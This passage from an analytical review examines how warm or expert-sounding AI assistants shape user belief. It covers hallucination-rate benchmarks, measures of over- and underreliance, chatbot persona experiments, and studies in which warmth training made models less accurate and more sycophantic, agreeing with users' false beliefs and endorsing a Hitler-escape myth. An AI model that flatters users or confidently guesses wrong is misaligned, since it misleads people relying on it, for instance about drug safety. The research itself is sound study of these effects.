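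The best argument for treating such cues as evidence is that users can rarely check an answer about drug interactions, so they have to judge it by other signs. A company that is careful about its assistant's manner may also be careful about its facts, so a polished manner could accompany accuracy even without causing it. Warmth might also change what an assistant does. An assistant trained to be considerate might ask which other medicines the patient takes before it answers, which could prevent a mistake.

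The opposing argument is that warmth and signs of expertise are informative in people because they are hard to fake. A pharmacist needs years of study to get a licence and can lose it. A developer can add friendliness or a claim to expertise with one sentence of instructions, and the developer of a bad assistant has at least as much reason to do so as the developer of a good one. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the warm assistant differed from the neutral one in its greetings, praise and emojis, but its arguments were the same. Warmth also helps us judge whether a person would lie to us, but an assistant with no wish to deceive anyone can still be wrong about ibuprofen, so good intentions are the wrong thing to look for.

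The second argument seems stronger for warmth than for expertise. A developer can make a claim to specialise true by connecting the assistant to a good database, but it is harder to say what would make a friendly tone true. If warmth training does lower accuracy, a friendly tone is evidence against the answer, and users who find it reassuring become more confident when they should become less so.

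How much extra belief a cue justifies depends on the product, and developers can measure this by comparing the assistant's accuracy with and without the cue. In an experiment where the researcher assigns the tone at random and keeps the content fixed, the tone carries no information about accuracy. Participants don't know that, and they rely on habits that serve them well with people. Their extra belief may therefore be reasonable given what they know and still exceed what the assistant's accuracy justifies. Excess persuasion is a fault in the assistant's design and doesn't imply that the user was foolish.

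### The same confidence from different models

A confident tone raises the same problem, and there are recent figures on it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks each model 3,000 factual questions on subjects that include health and law. A model can answer or say that it doesn't know. The company's page on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer.

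The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at their highest effort settings. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

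For a user who has just received an answer, the useful figure is the share of a model's answers, excluding refusals, that are right. It can be calculated from the published scores if partial answers are treated as refusals. People easily misread a rate of 50% as meaning that half of a model's answers are false.

| Model | Wrong guesses, as a share of all non-correct responses | Right, as a share of all questions | Right, as a share of answers given |
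|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 79% |

These questions are open-ended, so there is no 50% starting point. The last column shows how strongly a user should believe an answer if they have no other way to judge it. If all three models state their answers equally firmly, the same sentence justifies 96% belief when it comes from one model and 79% when it comes from another. Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but its answers are the least reliable because it also attempts many more of the questions that it can't answer. The questions are deliberately hard, so all three models should do better on everyday ones, and the gap between them may be smaller there.

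Knowing which company made an assistant doesn't help much either. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis has since revised the questions, and on the new set the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An assistant could keep the same personality through all of these releases while how much people should believe it went up and down.

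A confident tone could become evidence that an answer is right if it varied with the model's knowledge. Opus 5.5 answered about 17% of the questions incorrectly. If it sounded hesitant on most of those and firm on the rest, users would be justified in giving its firm answers more than a 79% chance of being right, and they could safely rely on its tone.

### Measuring what users do with the answers

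The subtraction requires a measurement of users as well as accuracy, and researchers disagree about how to make it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. They warn against only asking people how much they trust the system, since people may report high trust in one that happens to agree with them. Counting how often people agree with the advice isn't enough either, because agreement is good only when the advice is right.

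Ten of the 22 studies therefore looked at right and wrong advice separately. This shows underreliance (rejecting right answers) as well as overreliance (accepting wrong ones). The gap between the two agreement rates shows how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose users of a plain assistant accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and users of a friendly version accept 90% and 50%. Overreliance is 10 points higher with the friendly version, but the gap is still 40 points, so its users agree more often but distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well.

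Whether that does more harm than good depends on how accurate the assistant is and how harmful its mistakes are. If both versions are right 80% of the time, then over 100 questions users accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones from the friendly version. That seems worthwhile unless each of the 2 wrong answers leads a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen. A study that tested only wrong answers would miss the 8 additional right answers that users accepted. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have somewhat neglected underreliance, which 8 of the studies measured, compared with 13 for overreliance.

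Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) avoided this problem in *The Decision to Verify* by giving each participant three right and three wrong chatbot answers. They found that a warm style increased agreement with the wrong ones.

Agreement rates still include people who would have given the same answer anyway. Another ten studies in the review used measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which require people to answer both before and after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice.

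The difference can be large. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer to a two-option question, and 40 of them already believed it. Of the other 60, 15 switch to the wrong answer and 45 keep the right one. Overreliance is 55% (55 of 100), but the assistant changed only 15 people's minds, and relative self-reliance is 75% (45 of 60). The 40 who were already wrong still matter, because the assistant may have made them surer of their mistake. The remaining two studies used a third approach, by Cabitza and colleagues, which also classifies the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

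None of these measures is the same as excess persuasion. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time, does best by following it every time. This user's overreliance is 100% and the gap is zero, although the user's reasoning is sound. Researchers can see this only by asking how confident people are as well as what they choose.

People are well calibrated if, among the answers they are 80% sure of, about 80% are right. Calibration lets us estimate average excess persuasion as users' average confidence in the assistant's answers minus the share of those answers that are right. This works for users with different starting beliefs, provided those beliefs were well calibrated.

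The mix of right and wrong answers in an experiment has to match real use. Suppose users average 88% confidence in right answers and 78% in wrong ones. If half the answers in an experiment are wrong, average confidence is 83%, which is 33 points above the assistant's accuracy. If the real assistant is right 80% of the time, average confidence is 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 78, or 86%, which is only 6 points above its accuracy. Experimenters have good reasons to include many wrong answers, but they should reweight the results before drawing conclusions about a product. Even then, people who notice that half the answers are wrong may become warier than they would be in everyday use.

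### Questions with no correct answer

Calculating how much belief change accuracy would justify almost always requires someone to know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures come from tasks with a fixed answer, whereas the output of generative AI often has none. If a user asks whether a city should spend more on flood protection or on schools, there is no accuracy rate from which to calculate how much the user's belief should change. Accuracy can still be used for any factual parts of the question, such as how often the river floods.

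In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended to cover the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. By design, neither side was right, and every version of the assistant had the same prewritten arguments. Comparing the versions shows how much a friendly tone increased or reduced persuasion, but not whether participants should have changed their minds.

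Researchers can get a little closer to judging how much belief change is justified by varying the strength of the arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain assistant discussing flood barriers moves people 12 points with strong arguments and 4 with weak ones, while a friendly one moves them 14 and 11. Friendliness has shrunk the gap between strong and weak arguments from 8 points to 3. People have become less sensitive to argument quality, which is a reason for concern whatever one thinks about flood barriers. Ziegler and colleagues found much the same effect with a likable expert.

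Another option is to ask people again some weeks later. According to the elaboration likelihood model, belief changes from thinking about the arguments should last longer than changes from a superficial cue. But persistence is fairly weak evidence that someone had a good reason to change their mind, because people can believe a bad argument for years, and weak messages from credible sources sometimes gain influence over time.

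The most direct test is to tell people how they were persuaded and ask whether they stand by their new opinion. Researchers could explain that the developer chose the friendly tone, that other participants heard the same arguments in a plain voice, and that more people changed their minds after hearing the friendly version. Someone who still endorses the change has at least considered that the tone may have caused it. But some people will defend their new view to avoid looking gullible, and others will drop it because they resent the experiment. So researchers would need to give a similar explanation to people who heard the plain voice and compare how many in each group change back.

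## Making an assistant seem warm or expert, and what users perceive

To measure how much of a belief change comes from an assistant's manner, researchers need versions of the assistant that differ only in manner. These are hard to make because a developer who asks a language model to rewrite the warfarin answer in a friendlier voice may also get a longer answer, simpler words, a compliment to the patient or an extra warning. Any of these could change the patient's mind by itself.

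### What else changes with each cue

| Trait | Method | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Greetings and emojis | Length, formality |
| Warmth | Praise | Flattery, and a hint that the user is right |
| Warmth | Empathy | Length, readability, extra advice |
| Warmth | Further training | Possibly anything, including accuracy |
| Expertise | Stated credential | Nothing, if the researcher adds it outside the model |
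| Expertise | Technical language | Readability |
| Expertise | Citations | Length, and evidence that the user can check |
| Expertise | Confident tone | What the answer implies about its own reliability |
| Expertise | Better answers | Accuracy, and so the justified belief |

Greetings and emojis are the easiest cues to control, because a researcher can add them to a fixed answer. But in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the friendly answers were easier to read than the neutral ones, though both made the same arguments. The greetings also praised the user's question, so the experiment varied warmth and mild flattery together.

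Empathy is harder to separate from content. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior* lists ways a language model can show warmth when helping someone at work. It can acknowledge that a deadline is stressful, explain ideas with practical examples instead of jargon, and offer unrequested help, such as time-management tools. Only the first is purely a matter of manner. Similarly, an empathetic assistant might suggest a different painkiller to the warfarin patient, which is both kinder and better advice.

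The list also shows a problem with signalling expertise through technical language. If the warm version avoids jargon and the expert version uses it, no version can be both warm and expert. Stating a credential instead avoids this conflict. The researcher should display it outside the conversation, since putting "you specialise in drug safety" in the model's instructions may change its answer.

Labels can produce all four combinations of warmth and competence. In a pretest for *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people expected a travel chatbot described as a "trained professional travel assistant" to be warm and competent, a "shrewd travel executive" to be only competent, a "toddler" to be only warm, and an "inexperienced teenager" to be neither. But a toddler and an executive differ in much more than these two traits, as did the social groups that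 Linne and colleagues used.

A confident tone is ambiguous in a different way. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered people's trust and their agreement with the answers. But deleting a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" changes the content as well as the tone, because it removes information about reliability. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* also lists confidence, alongside emotional expressions, as a cue that may make a model seem more human.

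Researchers can also put the cue in a separate piece of text. *Watching AI Think* (2026) compared chatbots that displayed emotionally supportive "thinking", expert-sounding thinking, or no thinking. Supportive thinking raised perceived warmth from 4.01 with no thinking to 4.71. Neither kind had a significant effect on perceived competence, although the expert-sounding thinking was mainly meant to raise it.

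Warmth may be easier to convey in writing than competence. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had language models write messages in the voice of users with particular traits. Four human raters compared pairs of messages, and their choices matched the intended warmth better than the intended competence (0.75 against 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study used messages to a chatbot, not answers from one, but its results are a reason to be suspicious of any "expert" version of an assistant that hasn't been tested on readers.

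### Nine versions of a chatbot

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, analysed data from live chatbot conversations with 115 people, mostly students, with an average age of 21. They varied the chatbots' warmth and competence for 58 participants, and two kinds of empathy for the other 57. All the chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.0.

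Warmth and competence each had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level, which makes nine combinations. Every participant in the warmth and competence group had two exchanges with the chatbot at each combination, and discussed one assigned topic throughout, either biology, nineteenth-century US history, healthy living or relationships. After each pair of exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The researchers capped the chatbot's answers at eight sentences, which limited differences in length.

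The model's instructions described warmth as friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity. They described competence as intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence. "Warmth" therefore included honesty, and "competence" included both a confident tone and good answers.

Trust depended mostly on competence. It was 2.31 points higher at maximal than minimal competence, but only 0.60 points higher at maximal than minimal warmth. The evidence for an effect was also stronger for competence (χ² = 290) than for warmth (χ² = 20). Warmth and competence did not interact significantly (p = .900). Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.31 points, while competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

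Most of the gains in trust came between the minimal and medium levels. Medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, and maximal competence added only another 0.34. Medium warmth raised trust by 0.54 points, and maximal warmth added almost nothing (0.06), even though participants rated the maximally warm chatbot 1.08 points warmer than the medium one.

The large effect of competence is probably weak evidence about the effect of expertise labels. Participants rated the least competent chatbot about 3 points less useful and about 2 points more frustrating than the most competent one, which suggests that its answers were bad, not just modestly worded. It is sensible to trust a chatbot less after bad answers, but a line stating that an assistant specialises in drug safety gives users much less reason to change their minds.

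Participants rated the chatbots as more human-like when they discussed relationships or healthy living (4.09) than history or biology (3.32), but trust didn't differ detectably between these topics.

### Traits that leak into each other

The instructions also changed ratings of traits they were not meant to change. The table shows the difference in average rating between the minimal and maximal levels of each instruction. Affective empathy means sharing the user's feelings, and cognitive empathy means understanding the user's point of view.

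| Instruction | Warmth rating | Competence rating | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +2.31 | No clear change |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | No clear change | No clear change | +0.49 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.37 |

The more competent answers also seemed warmer, perhaps because a useless reply looks uncaring. The friendlier answers seemed somewhat more competent, which is the halo effect Chaiken found with the administrator who praised students.

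The warmth instruction raised trust by 0.60 points, but it would be unwise to credit all of that to friendliness, because the instruction also raised perceived competence by 0.40 points. The competence instruction raised trust by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence (2.31 divided by 2.97). At the same rate, the 0.40 points would account for about 0.3 points of trust, or half of warmth's total effect. This rough calculation assumes that the competence instruction affected trust only by changing how competent the chatbot seemed.

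Researchers therefore need manipulation checks for both traits in every version. If Kadambi and colleagues had asked only whether the warm chatbot seemed warm and the competent one competent, each manipulation would have seemed to change only the intended trait. Researchers can collect both ratings in a pilot study, then rewrite the friendly answer until it seems no more knowledgeable than the plain one. Affective empathy may be a good place to start, since it raised perceived warmth without clearly changing perceived competence.

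The cognitive empathy instruction raised ratings of the chatbot's ability to take the user's perspective by only 0.31 points, less than the affective instruction did (0.46). The cognitive instruction's effect on trust may therefore come more from making the chatbot seem capable than from making it seem understanding.

Researchers should also check that participants perceive the cue as intended. In *Bits and Biases*, Macieira, Costa Pinto and colleagues showed people identical recorded chats with a chatbot named Dave, changing only his picture. They expected an old Dave to seem warmer and a young one more competent. In the first study, which used illustrations, neither rating differed significantly. In the second, which used realistic photographs, the young Dave seemed warmer, and competence ratings again did not differ significantly. But participants guessed that the old Dave was about 45,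 so the second study hardly tested a stereotype of the elderly.

Other studies disagree about whether a warmer assistant also seems more competent. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), readers of a sample chat judged an agreeable chatbot more intelligent, conscientious and emotionally stable than a disagreeable one. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) reports that people found an IT support chatbot more competent and trustworthy when it responded to their emotions. However, the supportive thoughts in *Watching AI Think* had no significant effect on perceived competence.

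*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four chatbots, which varied in design and sociability. The human-like design had a name, emojis, informal language and varying response times. The sociable versions showed empathy and warmth and asked follow-up questions. The chatbot with both features seemed more human than the one with neither, but again not significantly more competent or intelligent. The human-like versions also wrote more, although nobody had instructed them to.

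Studies may disagree partly because they compare the warm chatbot with different cold versions. A disagreeable chatbot can seem stupid as well as rude, whereas a factual, task-oriented one gives users no reason to doubt its ability. If so, warmth should affect perceived ability most in experiments that make the cold version very cold.

### A missing interaction and a question about trust

Kadambi and colleagues could have missed a fairly large interaction between warmth and competence, as in Chaiken's first experiment, so their results don't establish that the two effects add up. The paper's standard errors show how large an interaction could have gone undetected.

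The effect of maximal rather than minimal warmth on trust, averaged over the three levels of competence, has a standard error of 0.144. At a single level of competence there is only a third as much data, so the standard error grows by √3. Comparing the effect at two levels increases it again, by √2:

0.144 × √3 × √2 ≈ 0.35

The interaction estimate, a difference of differences between the four extreme versions, has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the average effect of warmth (0.60). The true interaction would have to be about 1 point for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment is good evidence that competence mattered more to trust than warmth did, but weak evidence about whether the two reinforce each other.

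Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that warmth without competence made the assistant seem less human-like and users more frustrated. That would mean the effect of warmth depends on competence, but their test for this interaction on human-likeness was not significant (p = .154), and warmth reduced frustration on average.

A second limitation is that the study measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", and did not ask participants to state a belief before and after the conversation. A student can trust a chatbot that explains photosynthesis without changing any opinion, and a patient who distrusts chatbots can still find an argument about bleeding convincing. In the flood-barrier experiment, the assistant's manner affected how much people's opinions changed but did not detectably change their trust ratings.

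The participants also encountered all nine chatbots in turn, so the differences between the chatbots were obvious. A patient who uses only one assistant has nothing to compare it with and may react less to its manner.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues support their claim of no effect better. Their participants played a game for real rewards in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI. People gave almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. The effect may still vary by country. In exploratory comparisons with about 100 people per version, human-like design raised some measures of trust in Brazil and lowered self-reported trust in Japan. Entrusting points to a chatbot after a chat about food is also quite different from believing what it says about medicine.

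### Neutral assistants are already warm

Current models are friendly by default, so the plain version in a four-cell experiment, which is meant to be low in warmth, can still seem warm. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants rated even the neutral assistant 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found something similar in an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries. Participants chatted for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 78% described it as empathetic and 75% as conscious. These figures may partly reflect the questions, because when participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness.

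Americans have also come to describe AI in warmer terms. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 people between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...". A program scored each metaphor's warmth by comparing it with lists of warm and cold words, and its human-likeness by whether "he" or "she" fitted better than "it". Average warmth rose by 41% and human-likeness by 34%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

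The individual scores are crude: the program put "Shoddy thief" on the warm side, for example. The metaphors also describe AI in general rather than any particular assistant. But the trend is consistent with the high ratings of neutral chatbots, and it means that experiments from 2023 and 2026 may have had different starting points even if both used a "neutral" version.

If the baseline assistant is already warm, a study can miss an interaction between warmth and expertise. In this invented example, each number is the average shift in belief, in points. The example assumes that more warmth has no further effect once the assistant is as friendly as a typical current model.

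| | Cold | Default | Extra warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim to expertise | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Claim to expertise | 10 | 18 | 18 |

An experiment that compares the default with the extra-warm version finds no effect of warmth and no interaction. One that compares the cold version with the default finds an interaction of 5 points. Kadambi and colleagues observed this kind of levelling-off in trust, though not in belief, so the worry is more than theoretical.

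Studies should test at least three levels of warmth and report how warm users found each one. Developers could then separately assess the effects of making a friendly assistant friendlier and of making it cooler. The cold version needs care, because users who expect friendliness may read plainness as rudeness, and a model told to be cold may also leave out useful warnings.

### Smileys and human-like voices

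Emojis, a popular way to add warmth, can make a writer seem less competent. Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef (2018), in *The Dark Side of a Smiley*, asked 203 students in Amsterdam to judge an unfamiliar teammate from either a photograph or a short email. A smile in the photograph raised perceived warmth (from 4.26 to 5.30 out of 7) and competence (from 4.66 to 5.12). Two smileys in the email lowered perceived competence from 5.45 to 4.94, and their effect on warmth fell just short of significance.

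In a second experiment, with 90 people of 29 nationalities, smileys again lowered perceived competence, and participants wrote shorter replies to the sender (35 words on average, compared with 46). In a third experiment, with 85 Americans, smileys reduced perceived competence in an email about a staff meeting but not in one about a social gathering, where they increased perceived warmth.

The difference between settings has not held up well. *The Dark Versus Bright Side of a Smiley* (2023) reports a preregistered repeat of the third experiment, with 847 people, in which smileys lowered perceived competence and raised perceived warmth in both settings. The drop in perceived competence also fits a more recent University of Ottawa study, described in Nautilus' *This Is How People Who Use Emojis at Work Are Perceived* (2026), in which people judged the senders of instant messages more competent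 when the messages had no emojis.

All of these studies looked at human senders. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' human-like chatbots used emojis without a significant loss of perceived competence, but those conversations were informal and the emojis came with several other changes. None of this research tested emojis in answers about something as serious as internal bleeding.

If smileys do make an assistant seem less competent, an experiment's result could depend on which warmth cue it uses. Suppose an emoji reduces an assistant's credibility more when the assistant claims to be a specialist, because users expect specialists to be formal. An experiment using emoji would then show that warmth and expertise interfere with each other. An experiment using expressions of sympathy might show no interference if sympathy doesn't reduce credibility.

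Recording the same text in a friendly or a flat voice would vary warmth without changing the words, but the available evidence is less direct. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen's team at the University of Kansas. Users who found their assistant more human-like tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The survey can't establish which came first, since people who worry little about security may enjoy their assistants more. It also didn't measure whether users believed the assistants' answers or whether those answers were accurate.

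### Machines as objective or unfeeling

Users also bring beliefs about machines to the conversation. The most common metaphors Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). One participant described a robot that "processes information but has no feelings". Another liked the comparison with a human brain partly because AI works without emotions, and a third complained that it lacks the empathy that keeps decisions fair.

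People who see AI's lack of feeling as an advantage may take a plain answer as a sign of objectivity. Sympathy could make the assistant less credible to them but reassure people who think of AI as cold. Cheng and colleagues found only slight signs of such a trade-off. More human-like metaphors were slightly warmer (a correlation of 0.17) and very slightly less competent (−0.07). A better test would be to ask participants how objective they think AI is, before they use the assistant, and then check whether the effect of warmth depends on their answers.

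Users' beliefs about machines also affect how much an expertise label changes their view of an assistant. In the ten-country study, 90% of participants rated an ordinary chatbot as intelligent or somewhat intelligent. If patients already assume that an assistant knows about drugs, the line saying it specialises in drug safety adds little. When the label makes no difference in an experiment, the reason may only be that users already assumed the assistant was an expert.

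## Checking whether warmth training has changed the answers

Suppose a developer trains a friendlier version of an assistant, and more patients on warfarin now believe what it tells them about painkillers. The developer can attribute the increase to tone only if both versions give the same advice. Warmth training changes the model itself, so it may also change the advice, and the developer should grade the accuracy of both versions' answers before testing them on users. The grades also provide one of the two components of excess persuasion, the drop in how much belief the assistant's accuracy justifies.

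### Five models before and after warmth training

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) compared five language models before and after warmth training. The researchers began with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They removed unsuitable material, sorted the rest by type of request (factual questions, advice, creative writing and so on) and drew equal numbers of each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a much warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

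The researchers trained Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Qwen-32B, Mistral-Small and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. To track warmth, a program calculated how much more likely each model's replies would be after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer. Warmth rose sharply during the first two epochs and then levelled off. Because too much training can damage a model in other ways, the researchers tested the copies saved after the second epoch, which had most of the warmth.

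The original and warm versions then answered questions from four sets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded to sound like a relative asking for help. They took 500 questions from each of these three. The fourth set had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

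The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points after statistical adjustment for differences between models and question sets. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question an intriguing piece of history and suggested that declassified American documents supported the escape.

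The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Happiness, anger and closeness made no clear difference.

When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the warm versions had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. Not all of that gap is sycophancy. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the gap was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief. So the user's wrong belief accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points. The warm versions would probably have made most of the other additional errors anyway.

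### "10 to 30 points" and "30% less accurate"

The summary of the *Nature* paper reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average rise of 7.43. The earlier version of the paper gives results for each model, averaged over the four question sets. The table shows how many points higher each warm version's error rate was than its original's.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong belief | Sad user with wrong belief |
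|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's gap reached 10 points. Across all the moods and situations tested, with and without a wrong belief, about a third of the gaps were that large, and nearly all of those came from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's gap stayed between about 2 and 8 points throughout. The headline range therefore describes the bad cases, not the typical one. The average for sadness also combines opposite effects, since sadness widened the gap for three models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

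Press reports also confused percentage points with per cent. In a release for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) themselves wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Neuroscience News' *"Warm" AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* said warm chatbots were "10 to 30 percent more likely" to make factual errors.

On plain questions, the five models' average accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%, and their error rate rose from about 19% to 25%. In relative terms, that 7-point change is an 8% fall in accuracy and a 36% increase in errors. "30% less accurate" greatly exaggerates the typical loss, while "10 to 30 percent more likely" to make errors slightly understates it. The *Nature* paper gives a larger relative increase in errors, 60%, because it averages the increases for the four question sets, and one set, the conspiracy questions, started with very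 few errors.

These figures describe only the models. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask any users whether they believed the answers, so the study shows a fall in justified belief but not a rise in persuasion. If users believed both versions equally, excess persuasion would still grow by about 7 points on plain questions. If users noticed the extra mistakes and became warier, it might not grow.

### What the controls rule out

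Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls, including tests of general ability. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on a standard maths test and refused harmful requests about as often. On a broad knowledge test, only Llama-8B scored much lower (by 8.6 points). General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the warm versions' extra errors, especially since Llama-8B made almost no extra errors on plain questions. A developer who runs only the usual ability tests could miss the problem.

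Answer length was another possible cause of the rise in errors. The warm versions' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. The marking instructions may have contributed to this, because they told GPT-4o to accept an answer if any part was correct, which gives longer answers more chances. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 points.

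Some warm models also refused fewer questions. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, except on the conspiracy questions, where they counted them as correct. On the medical questions, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times in 14,000 attempts, and the warm version 50 times. If the original tended to refuse the hardest questions, some of the warm version's extra errors came from attempting them. But this can't explain the overall result, because Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B refused medical questions slightly more often after warmth training and still became much less accurate.

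The most important control was cold training. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold versions also had lower error rates than the warm versions in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. So training on these conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy.

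Cold training is not a neutral comparison, though. A direct style may improve accuracy by itself, as it seems to have done for Llama-70B, which improved by about 7 points on plain questions. Such a gain could hide some harm from training on old ChatGPT conversations. The cold GPT-4o also had gentler training than the warm one, because the researchers found cold training less stable. They did not make a cold version of Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

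Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of training them. Accuracy fell by less than it did after training, and less consistently. In the earlier version of the paper, the instructions lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points but raised Llama-70B's by 4.4. Telling a model to be warm can therefore reduce its accuracy, but the effect depends on the model.

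### Training on the same conversations without the warmth

A neutral comparison would train a model on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took about ten times as many conversations (15,870) from the same source, and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm ones. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in points, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the three question sets that both teams scored for accuracy.

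| Model | Unrewritten replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Training without added warmth did as much harm as warmth training. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. By their explanation, the models forget some of what they need for the tests, regardless of the tone they learn.

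This objection is serious, but it does not simply overturn the Oxford result. No model's maths score fell by more than 3 points in the Oxford study. Training on Shi and colleagues' unrewritten replies lowered DeepSeek-R1's maths score by 27 points and Llama's by 14, so it seems to have done broader damage. Their tests also often required a fixed answer format, which a model can get wrong after learning to chat, while the Oxford team marked free-form answers. And Shi and colleagues tested only small models.

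Neither team trained the same model on warm, cold and unrewritten replies, which would be the best way to test whether warmth itself caused the mistakes. For now, the results of cold training are fairly good evidence that warmth caused some of the loss of accuracy in the larger Oxford models. Shi and colleagues' results are a good reason not to blame warmth for every mistake that appears after warmth training. Users get a less accurate assistant either way, but developers need to know the cause to decide whether to change the tone or the training data.

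### Why warmth might cost accuracy

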